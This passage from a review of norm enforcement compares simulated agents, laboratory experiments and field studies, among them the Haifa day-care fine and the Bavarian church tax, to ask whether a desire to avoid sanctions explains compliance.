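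The experimenters also mixed internalisers with self-interested learners in populations of 50, and averaged the results over 25 runs. The more internalisers there were, the more transactions succeeded. But the learners also couldn't recognise norms and never punished anyone, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from internalisation and how much from these other abilities. Isolating the effect of internalisation would require a third kind of agent that recognises norms and punishes violators but always calculates whether to comply.

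In a population of only internalisers, if no agent knew the norms at the start, none ever recognised them. Having 10 percent of the agents know them at the start was enough for the norms to spread. In the early stages, then, these agents lacked information, and a stronger aversion to penalties wouldn't have helped them.

The agents could break a norm in an emergency, as a driver might to make way for an ambulance, but onlookers counted this as an unpunished violation, which lowered the norm's salience. Occasional emergencies did no harm, but when they were frequent, agents stopped complying automatically and went back to calculating whether to comply.

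### Emotions as sanctions

Most everyday sanctions are milder than a fine. People who push into a queue may get nothing worse than angry looks, which deter them only if they mind. *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) studies such sanctions by simulating 400 agents that have to buy food from a shop serving eight customers at a time. Each agent loses one point of health per step and dies if its health reaches zero. The norm is to wait in line.

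An agent called Noe gets angry with queue-jumpers and is pleased with those who wait. It also reacts to others' emotions, and their anger makes it feel something like shame. To choose an action, it estimates the outcome of complying with or violating the norm and multiplies that estimate by a factor that depends on the emotions around it. Tzeng and colleagues compared a society of these agents with three other societies, averaging the results over ten runs of 3,000 steps each.

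| Society | Share of cases in which agents obeyed the norm | Deaths | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents always obey | Always, by design | 55.3 | 8.95 |
| Agents face no sanctions | 22% | 81.6 | 5.45 |
| Agents learn from sanctions alone | 88% | 169.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe agents | 99% | 54.0 | 8.95 |

Sanctions alone raised compliance from 22 to 88 percent, a considerable success for the norm itself. But this society took about 1,500 steps to settle down, compared with about 100 for the Noe agents, and in the meantime agents that hadn't yet learned to queue took advantage of those that had. Many of the obedient agents died waiting, and more than twice as many agents died as in the society without sanctions. The average wait was short partly because these deaths left the survivors with fewer competitors for food.

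Tzeng and colleagues conclude that combining sanctions with emotions enforces norms better than sanctions alone. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the Noe agents, which combine the two, also consider the likely consequences of their actions, including death, and the sanction-only agents don't. Foresight could account for part, perhaps most, of the difference.

The emotional effect follows from the set-up, because every Noe agent is built to mind disapproval. It receives a reward of 1 for complying and feeling good about it, and loses 1 for violating the norm and feeling bad. It always perceives the others' emotions correctly, and no agent fakes an emotion. The simulation includes no agent like the owner who has a driverless car speed to show off, so it can't show how many such agents the queue could withstand.

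### Agents that learn from penalties

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. A desire not to be sanctioned is a negative number in that reward. A threat that nobody has ever carried out has no effect on a basic program of this kind, as with the learners that Brafman and Tennenholtz studied.

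Learners also have to discover how to enforce norms, which is difficult if violations are rare. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Raphael Köster and colleagues found that adding "spurious" norms, or silly rules, which do neither harm nor good, can help agents learn both to enforce rules and to comply with them. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) had already reported this effect.

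A likely explanation is that a ban on something harmless but common gives agents more practice at punishing violations, which then helps them enforce the rules that matter. This resembles Galan and Izquierdo's finding that a norm lasted longer when agents had more reason to break it. It also complicates the idea that a good set of norms should be no harsher than necessary, since seemingly pointless rules may help sustain enforcement.

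In Köster's study, a hand-written classifier sorted behaviour into approved and disapproved, so the agents didn't have to work out the rules. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with a classifier that each agent learns for itself.

In the simulation by Vinitsky and colleagues, an agent can "zap" another agent within range, which punishes the target. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the program records who could have zapped whom, what the first agent saw, and whether it zapped. All agents can read all the records. The researchers compare this to gossip, or to a shared database in which cars log each time one driver honks at another.

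Each agent uses the records to predict whether the group would approve of what it sees another agent doing. The agents also have a built-in motive to punish whatever the group disapproves of. If a few agents happen to punish the same behaviour early on, the others learn to expect disapproval of it and join in. In two games in which agents were tempted to let others do the work, groups of these agents developed norms that reduced free-riding, and they earned more per agent. The norm they arrived at depended partly on chance and wasn't always the best one available.

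Not sanctioning a behaviour counts as approval in these records. An agent that ignores a violation to save itself trouble therefore teaches all the others that the behaviour is acceptable. Leniency does more damage here than in Axelrod's game, where it only left one defector unpunished.

Vinitsky and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every agent a motive to join the group in punishing. They justify this with evidence that people have such a motive, and a designer who controls all the agents could program it. In an open system, however, owners would have a reason to remove it, since an agent that never spends time zapping others can still benefit from the norms that other agents enforce. As in Axelrod's metanorms game and the EMIL-I-A simulations, the aversion to sanctions works because the program also ensures that some agents impose them.

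*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) tries to give simulations of this kind a firmer theoretical basis by using the idea of a correlated equilibrium, in which agents coordinate by responding to a shared signal and no agent gains by being the only one to ignore it. Traffic lights at a busy junction are an example. Like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, they would mostly work without fines.

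*NormGym* (2026) tests what a newcomer can learn about the norms of an established community. The newcomer has its own task in a grid world and has to infer the norms from how the others behave and from the sanctions it sees or receives. Some norms forbid entering certain places, some require agents to respect the order of a queue, and others depend on which group an agent belongs to or who is already using a resource.

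The designers made the norms arbitrary so that a new agent can't succeed just by recalling human customs from its training. Watching others comply helps it rule out some possible norms, but a sanction is more direct evidence of what the community forbids. The agent often gets that evidence by being sanctioned itself, so however much it dislikes sanctions, it may have to receive a few before it can tell which of its actions provoked them.

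## Laboratory experiments on sanctions and rule-following

The agents in these simulations are averse to penalties because somebody programmed them to be, whereas people in laboratory experiments bring their own motives. Experimenters can add a sanction, remove it or change its size while keeping everything else the same, so they can measure something close to Meyer's counterfactual, the difference between behaviour with and without a sanction.

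### Public goods games with and without punishment

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four. In each period, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project, keeping the rest. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so contributing one token left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off but the group as a whole 0.6 better off. If everybody contributed everything, each member earned 32 tokens. If one member kept everything while the other three contributed everything, the free rider earned 44 and the others 24.

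In half of the periods, the students then saw what the others in their group had contributed and could punish them. Each punishment point reduced the target's earnings for that period by 10 percent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. The instructions used neutral language, describing punishment only as assigning "points".

Some students stayed in the same group for ten periods, while others joined a new group every period. The table gives their average contributions out of 20 tokens.

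| | All periods, no punishment | All periods, punishment possible | Final period, no punishment | Final period, punishment possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each period | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

If everyone had been selfish and expected the same of others, the possibility of punishment would have made no difference. Punishing costs tokens and gains the punisher nothing, especially when the punisher is about to join another group. But the students did punish, often harshly. In the stable groups, those who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. Such a punishment would have left a free rider who had 44 tokens with about 14. Three points would have been enough to make free riding less profitable than contributing everything.

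The threat of punishment also raised contributions before anyone had been punished. When the experimenters allowed punishment after ten periods without it, contributions jumped in the next period, although students always chose their contributions before anybody could punish. Contributions dropped just as quickly when the experimenters stopped allowing it. This looks like deterrence, since students who had come to value contributing for its own sake would presumably have kept it up for a while.

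In these groups, a dislike of losing tokens was enough to keep contributions high, as long as some members were willing to pay to punish. Fehr and Gächter attribute that willingness to anger at free riders. Axelrod's simulated agents had nothing like this anger, so punishment died out among them.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, repeated the experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten periods, and a punishment point now cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. The possibility of punishment raised contributions in 11 of the cities but had no significant effect in the other five. The results for some of the cities show how much the effect varied:

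| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in all 16 cities punished free riders to a fairly similar extent. In some cities, they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a correlation of −0.90. Revenge is a likely motive, because students who had been punished in one period tended to punish cooperators more in the next.

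Antisocial punishment weakens the incentive to contribute even if everyone hates losing tokens. A student who contributes ten more tokens gets four back from the project, for a net loss of six. Contributing more is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the student's penalties by more than six tokens. In Boston, students spent an average of 2.74 tokens on punishing somebody who had contributed 11 to 20 tokens less than they had, but only 0.96 on somebody who had contributed 1 to 10 less. If all three of the others behaved like this, a student who moved from the lower range to the higher one would save about 16 tokens in penalties. Where cooperators are punished as much as free riders, contributing more would not reduce the student's penalties.

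A desire not to be sanctioned supports a norm only if compliance makes a sanction less likely. Boella and van der Torre's definition meets this condition by attributing to the normative system a desire not to punish anyone who has not committed a violation, but a group of angry strangers may not have that desire.

Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law was weak, and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. These are correlations between national surveys and the behaviour of students in one or two cities per country, so they can't show what causes what. But they suggest that the same sanctions may work less well where people have less confidence in the police and the courts.

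### Rules that people follow without sanctions

Gächter and colleagues studied how people behave when there is an explicit rule that nobody enforces, whereas Fehr and Gächter's students were not told how much they ought to contribute. Each participant, alone at a computer, moves a circle across the screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. Participants start with 20 units of money, worth $1 in total, and lose one unit per second. The light turns green after 12 seconds. According to the instructions, the rule is to wait for green, but participants earn the most by moving as fast as possible. Jumping the light harms nobody and carries no penalty.

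About two thirds of the 7,732 people who did this task online waited, which meant giving up roughly half of what they could have earned. The share was 70 percent among those who went straight to the task and 58 percent among those who first answered questions about what waiting would cost them. Thinking about the money therefore reduced compliance, but most people still complied.

The result doesn't seem to depend on the traffic light. When the researchers replaced it with a cross above a grey waiting area, 60 percent of 1,251 participants waited. In replications of the traffic light version, the share who waited was 60 percent among 103 students in a Nottingham laboratory, 53 percent among 10- to 20-year-olds in Berlin and 58 percent among 363 Americans from another online panel. In a different task, the rule was to put balls into a blue bucket, although a yellow one paid more. Across five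 countries, 56 percent of 1,138 participants followed it.

Gächter and colleagues explain rule-following by four motives: respect for the rule, incentives, social expectations and concern for others. In the basic task, incentives favour breaking the rule and nobody else is affected, so only respect for the rule and social expectations can explain why people wait. Social expectations can influence people even when they are alone, because they have beliefs about what others do and approve of. When the researchers asked 99 people who had never done the task, 90 percent thought most others would consider jumping the light inappropriate.

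To separate respect for the rule from social expectations, Gächter and colleagues had new participants choose whether to wait at the light in five scenarios. One group's scenarios differed in how many other people waited, from hardly anyone to almost everyone, and another group's differed in how many people disapproved of jumping the light. About a fifth of participants waited in every scenario, which the researchers treat as a minimum estimate of respect for the rule. About 30 percent waited only if enough others did so or disapproved of jumping, and about a third never waited. The remaining participants showed no consistent pattern.

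When participants repeated the task alone, 77 percent waited at the light, but only 55 percent did when they watched six others all jump it. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, also found that violations led to further violations. A sanction that prevents visible violations might therefore improve the behaviour of people who aren't afraid of it.

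In their last experiment, Gächter and colleagues added the missing motives one at a time, with about 500 people in each condition.

| Condition | Share who waited |
|---|---|
| Rule only | 55% |
| Jumping the light also cancels a 1-dollar donation to the Red Cross | 61% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of losing all earnings from the task for jumping | 62% |
| The same, but with a 90% chance of losing them | 78% |

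Waiting costs about half of a participant's earnings, so by Becker's condition the threat should work on someone who cares only about money if the probability of punishment is above about one half. A 10 percent chance is far below that, and it had almost no effect. Participants in that condition presumably disliked losing their money as much as those who faced a 90 percent chance. This is a very direct test of whether a desire not to be sanctioned is enough, and in the 10 percent condition it was not.

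Even with a 90 percent chance of losing everything, 22 percent of participants went through the red light. Gächter and colleagues suggest that some of them were gambling and others expected most people to break the rule. About 6 percent broke it regardless of what others did, perhaps out of defiance.

Under the strong threat, 78 percent of participants waited, including 55 percent who would probably have waited with no penalty and no charity involved. This resembles the imaginary railway where most passengers would buy tickets even without fines. But the comparison makes sanctions look a little weaker than they are, because a threat can't affect people who would have waited anyway. Only 38 percent jumped the light under the weak threat, and the strong threat stopped about two fifths of them.

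The participants may also have just been doing what the researcher seemed to want. Gächter and colleagues reply that rules demand a certain behaviour, so they set out to study how people respond to such demands. That seems fair for rules issued by an authority, but it is unclear how well the result applies to an authority that people don't trust. Some participants may also have followed the rule to avoid having to think. Hoeft and colleagues (2025) argue that when little is at stake, legal norms simplify a decision instead of adding considerations to it. The lower compliance among people who had to work out the cost first is consistent with this.

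### Stating the rule and explaining the penalty

When Fehr and Gächter's students couldn't punish each other, their average contributions fell to about 2 or 3 tokens out of 20 by the tenth period. Of the 239 people who did the traffic light task three times alone, after answering the questions about money, 50 percent waited the first time, 63 percent the second and 59 percent the third. One difference is that the traffic light task has an explicit rule. Another is that a person who jumps the light takes nothing from anyone, while a person who contributes to a project sees others profit from it.

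Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova tested the effect of an explicit rule by adding an "obligation", a requested minimum contribution, to a public goods game. In *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games* (2006), they report that higher minimums led to higher average contributions even when the incentives were the same. The obligation changed how fast contributions declined but didn't stop the decline. Raising the minimum partway through led to a temporary recovery, while lowering it didn't alter the decline.

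Galbiati and Vertova's later experiments, reported in *How laws affect behavior* (2014), combined obligations with incentives too weak to make a selfish person comply. Obligations alone had a sizeable effect, and with the weak incentives they strongly sustained cooperation.

This seems to conflict with the traffic light experiment, where a weak sanction had no effect. Perhaps many people will contribute as long as others do, and a weak penalty may reassure them that others will, even if it doesn't frighten them. The traffic light experiment involves no joint project, so participants need this reassurance less. If this conjecture is right, a small sanction can help a norm for reasons that have little to do with anyone's desire to avoid the sanction.

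*Punish and Voice* examines what happens when people can state the norm themselves. The experiment had twelve groups of four in each of three treatments. All groups played an ordinary public goods game for the first ten rounds and the last ten. In the middle ten rounds, group members in one treatment could punish each other, giving up 1 token to remove 3 from the target. In another, they could only send a message saying how much one should contribute and why, choosing between three reasons: that everybody would be better off, that it was what one should do, or that there would otherwise be consequences. In the third treatment, they could do both.

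| Average contribution out of 20 | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 8.3 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| Punishment only | 6.3 | 10.7 | 3.8 |
| Both | 8.2 | 14.5 | 9.1 |

Groups that could both punish and send messages contributed the most. Their members assigned an average of 0.16 punishment points, compared with 1.24 in the groups that could only punish, and their earnings in the middle rounds were 31 percent higher. Messages alone worked about as well as the combination for five rounds and then lost their effect, much like the obligations without incentives in Galbiati and Vertova's study.

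The advantage of combining punishment with messages over punishment alone is probably smaller than it looks in the middle column, because the groups that could only punish started with lower contributions. From each treatment's starting level, contributions rose by 6.2 tokens with both options, 4.4 with punishment alone and 1.6 with messages alone.

The last ten rounds are more relevant to internalisation because nobody could punish or send messages any more. Groups that had been able to do both contributed slightly more than in their first ten rounds, while the others contributed clearly less. A penalty that comes with an explanation may therefore still affect behaviour after it ends. But contributions declined in all three treatments during these rounds, so the effect might not have lasted.

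It is also hard to say why the messages helped. *Punish and Voice* attributes the effect to the norm becoming more salient, as in the EMIL-I-A simulations. But each message also named an amount, which made it easier for a group to agree, and one of the three reasons given was a threat. The paper acknowledges that Janssen and colleagues got a different result in an experiment with free communication, where cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication combined with punishment.

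### How sanctions can weaken other motives

Villatoro and colleagues' simulated agents add their normative and self-interested motives together, so a small penalty can only help. People may not combine their motives this way, because a material sanction may weaken their moral or social reasons to comply, an effect called crowding out.

Suppose breaking a norm would gain somebody 10 and their moral reasons against it count for 11, so they comply. An authority then introduces a fine with an expected cost of 3. If the motives added up, the total of 14 would make compliance more secure. But if the fine leads the person to set the moral reasons aside, only the 3 remains against a gain of 10, so they break the norm. An expected fine of more than 10 would make them comply again. The most harmful sanction is therefore large enough to change how people think about the decision but too small to deter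 them.

*Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports two studies of situations where cooperating conflicts with self-interest. People cooperated less under a weak sanctioning system than under none. The second study suggested that this was because sanctions led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. People who might have cooperated because they thought it was right, without considering the penalty, may instead consider their own interests and notice that the penalty is small.

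Researchers have proposed several other mechanisms. People can see a fine as a price, and feel entitled to what they have bought when they pay it. Parents apparently reacted this way in a field study of a day-care centre that began fining them for arriving late. Sanctions may also reduce trust. If everybody complies under threat, people may conclude that the others are merely afraid and expect them to stop when the threat ends. Research by Chen, Pillutla and Yao supports this account, since cooperation tends to drop when a sanctioning system disappears.

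Legal sanctions can also replace informal ones. In a public goods experiment, Kube and Traxler (2010) found that legal sanctions partly crowded out people's own efforts to enforce the norm. This reduced the benefit of the law, but compliance still rose and enforcement became cheaper.

Sanctions don't always crowd out moral motivation. The 10 percent threat in the traffic light experiment didn't make people less likely to wait, even though jumping the light took money from a charity and so gave them a moral reason to wait that the threat could have crowded out. Fehr and Gächter's data also show little sign of lasting damage. Among the groups that stayed together, those that had already played with punishment contributed an average of 7.4 tokens when they later played without it, compared with 7.6 for those that played without punishment first. Earlier punishment doesn't seem to have made these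 students better or worse at cooperating without it, though only ten groups stayed together.

A sanction seems to weaken or strengthen moral reasons depending on what people take it to mean. Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca (2014) told students that they would lose their £2 payment for taking part in an experiment if they arrived more than 15 minutes late. One group was told that latecomers would forfeit the money because they caused a lot of inconvenience, and the other that the money would compensate the research project for the financial effects of lateness. In the first group 80 percent arrived on time, compared with 60 percent in the second. Both groups stood to lose the same amount, so a dislike of losing £2 can't explain the difference.

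A severe sanction can indicate that an offence is serious, but apparently only if people respect whoever imposes it. Mulder and colleagues (2009) told students that the penalty for cheating in an exam was either a mild rebuke or expulsion from the exam. The harsher penalty increased disapproval of cheating only among students who trusted their university. Similarly, Verboon and Van Dijke (2011) found that severe penalties for plagiarism made students more willing to comply only if the rules applied to everyone. Both studies measured what students said, which may differ from what they would do.

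The form of the sanction may also matter. In a laboratory experiment on theft, Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) varied whether punishment was monetary and whether the procedure was severe (tending to convict the innocent) or lenient (tending to acquit the guilty). Non-monetary punishment combined with a severe procedure reduced stealing the most. Rizzolli and Tremewan think that fines and lenient procedures may convey less moral condemnation.

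### Raising the sanction when inspectors can respond

In these experiments, the probability of punishment was either fixed or left to angry participants. In Tsebelis's inspection game, by contrast, a heavier sanction leads inspectors to inspect less, until the violation rate returns to its original level. Rauhut (2009) tested this prediction in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* with 196 participants, half of whom could steal from each other while the other half could inspect them.

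*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes the experimental design. Participants first earned money in a quiz. In each of 30 periods, the computer paired two potential thieves and assigned each an inspector. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned the inspector 10 if it uncovered a theft. The penalty for a thief was 6 points in half the periods and 25 in the other half, and the researchers reversed the order in half the sessions.

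Inspecting is worthwhile if the theft rate is above 5/10, so in equilibrium people should steal half of the time under either penalty. The heavier penalty should lower the inspection rate from 5/6 (83 percent) to 5/25 (20 percent). In the experiment, it reduced both theft and inspection. In slides from a 2006 talk, Rauhut estimated that theft fell by 21 percentage points and inspection by only 15.

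Tsebelis was therefore right that inspectors do less when penalties rise, but wrong, at least over 15 periods, that violators don't respond. Theft fell because the inspectors adjusted too little. They inspected more than 20 percent of the time under the heavy penalty, so stealing lost money on average, and less than 83 percent under the light penalty, so stealing was profitable. Potential thieves who noticed how often inspectors checked would have behaved much as Becker predicts.

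Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not perfectly rational. They reproduced the pattern in simulations by adding random errors to how agents learn and decide. Rauhut found that participants learned only slowly in this game. If slow learning explains the deterrence, the effect of a heavier penalty might shrink as inspectors gain experience, and real police have far more than the experiment's 15 periods to gain it.

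### Small stakes and short horizons

The inspectors also had very little reason to learn faster. According to the slides, a point was worth 2 cents to an inspector, so an inspection cost 10 cents and a successful one earned 20. If the theft rate was 40 percent, an inspector who kept inspecting lost an average of 2 cents per period. A police force would probably notice sooner if it were wasting a tenth of its budget on unnecessary patrols.

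Low stakes probably affect rule-following too. In the traffic light task, waiting cost less than 50 cents. The experiments show that many people will pay that much to follow a pointless rule, but they don't show how many would give up a week's wages to do so. Larger stakes might weaken respect for rules more than they weaken deterrence, because an authority can raise a fine as the gain from breaking a rule grows, but can't raise people's respect for the rule in the same way.

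Internalisation may take years, so it is hard to observe in such short experiments. The ten rounds after punishment ended in *Punish and Voice* can only show whether a habit lasts for part of an afternoon. Duration also mattered in Axelrod's simulation, where the metanorm looked stable until Galan and Izquierdo ran the program for longer.

The participants were mostly students and American online workers, and the main traffic light experiments date from 2014 to 2018. Participants could not bribe anyone, hide what they had done or leave for a group with other rules. A commuter who decides every morning whether to buy a 3-euro ticket risks more money than most of these participants did, and has years to learn how rarely inspectors check tickets.

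## Field experiments and records of enforcement

Researchers who study real enforcement can follow people for weeks or years while they risk their own money. But the researchers can seldom vary one motive at a time, and they often learn of a violation only if someone recorded it. The best-known field study of a small fine took place in day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Boella and van der Torre use it to motivate their theory.

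### The fine for late parents

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late pickups at ten day-care centres for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four in the afternoon. When a parent came late, a teacher had to stay with the child, but the parents' contract didn't mention any consequence. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. They added the fines to the monthly bill, then dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17. The other four centres never had one.

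| Average late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (before the fine) | Weeks 5–8 (fine) | Weeks 9–12 (fine) | Weeks 13–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (after the fine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 17.6 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |

Assuming every child attended five days a week, the share of pickups that were late rose from about 5 percent before the fine to about 12 percent by the end of the fine period. Most parents came on time throughout.

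Nothing suggests that the parents liked being fined, so the last clause of Boella and van der Torre's definition was presumably true of them. They also expected the fine, since a teacher was waiting with the child and they were certain to be caught, yet they complied less than before.

The small size of the fine can explain why parents kept coming late, but not why they came late more often. The fine was 10 shekels, at a time when a parking ticket cost 75 and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 an hour. By Becker's condition, a parent who values an extra half hour at 30 shekels still gains 20 after paying the fine. But that parent gained the full 30 before there was a fine, so the fine reduced the gain from being late. Boella and van der Torre's model can't explain the increase either, because a fine only adds one more unfulfilled desire to the option of being late. For lateness to rise, the fine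 must also have changed what the parents believed or what else they cared about.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer an explanation of each kind, the first of which concerns beliefs. Since the contract didn't mention lateness, parents may have feared that a centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expel the child. Suppose a parent put the chance of this at 2 percent and would have paid 2,000 shekels to avoid it. The expected loss was then 40 shekels, more than a gain of 30 from arriving late. Once the centre announced a fine, the parent could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen.

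The formal version of this argument has two types of owner, a severe one who can expel children and a mild one who can only charge a fine. Parents don't know which type they face, so they keep their lateness just low enough that neither type would act. An owner who charges a fine reveals that she is mild, and from then on parents come as late as they like, even if she withdraws the fine. On this account, the parents had been responding to deterrence all along, and the fine replaced the uncertain threat of expulsion with a small, known charge.

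The second explanation is that the fine crowded out a sense of obligation. Before the fine, parents may have seen a teacher who stayed late as doing them a favour they shouldn't abuse. Afterwards they could see her extra time as a service with a price. This fits the rise in lateness but not the last four weeks, when the fine was gone and parents still didn't treat her time as a favour again. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and admit that needing three norms to explain three facts may not look ideal. The first explanation accounts for those weeks more easily, since parents couldn't unlearn what they had found out about the owner. It also fits the gradual rise, if parents were testing how much lateness the centres would tolerate.

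A third possibility is that lateness persists once it is common, because one more late parent adds little work for a teacher who has to stay anyway. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data can't show which explanation is correct.

### Did it happen again?

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein had doubts about the data. Bet On It's *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes him complaining that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy and that he couldn't talk to the teachers.

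Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment with changes that Rubinstein had suggested. The main change was that the managers agreed to let him telephone them and ask about it. The researchers again used ten centres, six of them with a fine of 10 shekels, and this time recorded each family's lateness. Lateness rose under the fine and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before the fine. If the fine had mainly destroyed a sense of duty, one might have expected the punctual families to change most, since duty had presumably kept them on time. But families that were often late may have had the most use for extra time.

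A repetition by the same researchers is less convincing than one by somebody else. In a survey, online workers who read about such a day-care centre answered as ordinary deterrence predicts. They expected to be late less often with a fine, and went back to their earlier answers once it was gone. However, people may not foresee how they would behave after paying a fine for a few weeks.

Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, introduced fines for late pickups at its 32 municipal after-school centres in January 2013. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) estimate that late pickups fell by about 40 percent, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013.

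The town's fine differed from the one in Haifa in almost every respect. It rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, from 1 euro to 10 euros per quarter of an hour. A couple with two children, both working full time on the minimum wage, would pay 12 euros for an hour's delay, more than either parent earned in an hour. The town also warned that it might exclude children whose parents were repeatedly late, but did not say exactly when it would do so. A working group that included parents had spent a year designing the scheme, and the town justified it by citing the trouble that lateness caused the staff.

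Deschamps and Pénin credit all these differences, but the town introduced them together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. The unspecified threat of exclusion preserved the uncertainty that the Haifa fine may have removed. The evidence is rougher than in Haifa because there was no comparison group and only 11 centres had usable records for 2012. Across those 11, total late pickups between January and May fell from 271 to 157, but they rose in three centres and stayed the same in one.

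### A tax that nobody enforced

Researchers had to guess at the parents' motives in Haifa, but a local church tax in Bavaria lets us study motives more directly. Protestants there owe between 5 and 100 euros a year, depending on their income. The law obliges them to pay, and the church could have detected every evader by checking payments against state tax records, but it had never done so. It also welcomes overpayments as donations. In *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014) linked the church's payment records to the state tax records, so they knew what each of 35,603 people owed and had paid.

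Twenty-one percent of those who received the church's usual letter in 2012 paid at least what they owed, and nine in ten of the rest paid nothing. J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany* reports that fewer than 9 percent of members attend services, so religious devotion is not an obvious explanation for the payments. Churchgoers may well be over-represented among those who pay, however.

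Mistaken fear of an audit explains little of the compliance. To test whether people paid because they believed the church might check, Dwenger and colleagues had it send some members a letter stating that it did not verify anybody's income. Those who had paid in full the year before changed their behavior little, and previous evaders paid slightly less.

More than half of the people who paid at least what they owed paid exactly that amount. Payments clustered sharply there even among people who knew that nobody would check. A person who only wants to support the parish has no reason to stop at 25 euros rather than 20 or 30. Guilt about underpaying should leave a gap just below the amount owed but not above it, but the data show a dip on both sides. Dwenger and colleagues conclude that these people felt a duty to comply, which is close to what Gächter and colleagues call respect for rules.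 Some of them might instead have wanted to give a little and copied the figure in the tax schedule because it was convenient. The people who paid more than they owed can't have been following the schedule, and they seem to have valued giving for its own sake.

The church sent other members letters announcing that it would verify the income of 10, 20 or 50 percent of its members. Previous evaders who received these letters were almost 30 percent more likely to raise their payments than those who knew there would be no checks. Still, the share of the tax that evaders left unpaid fell by less than 3 percent, and a 50 percent chance of a check had about the same effect as a 10 percent chance.

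Becker's condition may explain why the threat had so little effect. The church didn't impose a fine or mention one in its letters. If evaders who are caught only have to pay what they owed, evading costs less on average than paying whenever detection is less than certain. Someone who owes 25 euros and faces a 50 percent chance of a check would lose 12.50 euros on average by evading, and 25 by paying. To make paying the better choice, the church would have to add a fine of more than 25 euros, or more than 225 euros if it checked only 10 percent of members.

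In another version of the letter, the church announced that it would check half of the people who paid 10 euros or less and nobody who paid more. Payments clustered just above 10 euros. Dwenger and colleagues estimate that this threat raised the payments of those it affected by 45 percent, compared with 29 percent when everyone faced a 50 percent chance of a check. But a person who owes 100 euros and pays 11 avoids the check while still evading most of the tax. The desire not to be sanctioned leads people to do whatever avoids the sanction, which is what the norm requires only if the authority has designed enforcement so that avoiding the sanction takes full compliance.

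None of the audit threats had a significant effect on people who were already paying in full. The published article, *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2016), reports no crowding out. The contrast with Haifa may arise because the fine there set a price at which parents could be late as often as they liked, whereas a letter about audits doesn't give taxpayers anything to buy.

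The church also offered some members a chance to be thanked by name in a newspaper, or to win up to 1,000 euros, if they paid at least 5 euros on time. The rewards made previous evaders less likely to raise their payments, while donors gave more. Dwenger and colleagues think the offers made the tax look voluntary, which encouraged people who liked giving and reassured those who didn't want to pay.

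A shorter letter, with the deadline and the amounts on its front page, was the simplest change and among the most effective. It made evaders 65 percent more likely to increase their payments than the usual letter did. Some evaders had apparently not yet recognised that a norm existed and applied to them, which in Castelfranchi's sequence comes before weighing the tax against a sanction.

### Why most people pay their other taxes

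Most people pay income tax even though audits are rare, which seems odd if four in five people evade a tax that nobody enforces. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) cites an Internal Revenue Service estimate that Americans understated their individual income taxes by about 17 percent of the amount owed in 2014 to 2016. One could take this as evidence of widespread honesty.

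Henrik Kleven, one of the church-tax researchers, had already found a different explanation in Denmark. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), he and his colleagues describe an experiment in which the Danish tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of about 40,000 taxpayers. Employers and banks report most Danish income directly to the authority. Taxpayers concealed almost none of this income, but roughly 40 percent of the income that only they reported.

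The probability of detection can explain the pattern, but a general willingness to obey tax law can't, because the same people could be honest about their wages and dishonest about cash from a side job. Even when the audit rate is low, anybody who leaves out a salary that the employer has reported is almost certain to be caught, because a computer can compare the tax return with the employer's report. The relevant p in Becker's condition is therefore close to 1 for wages and much lower for cash.

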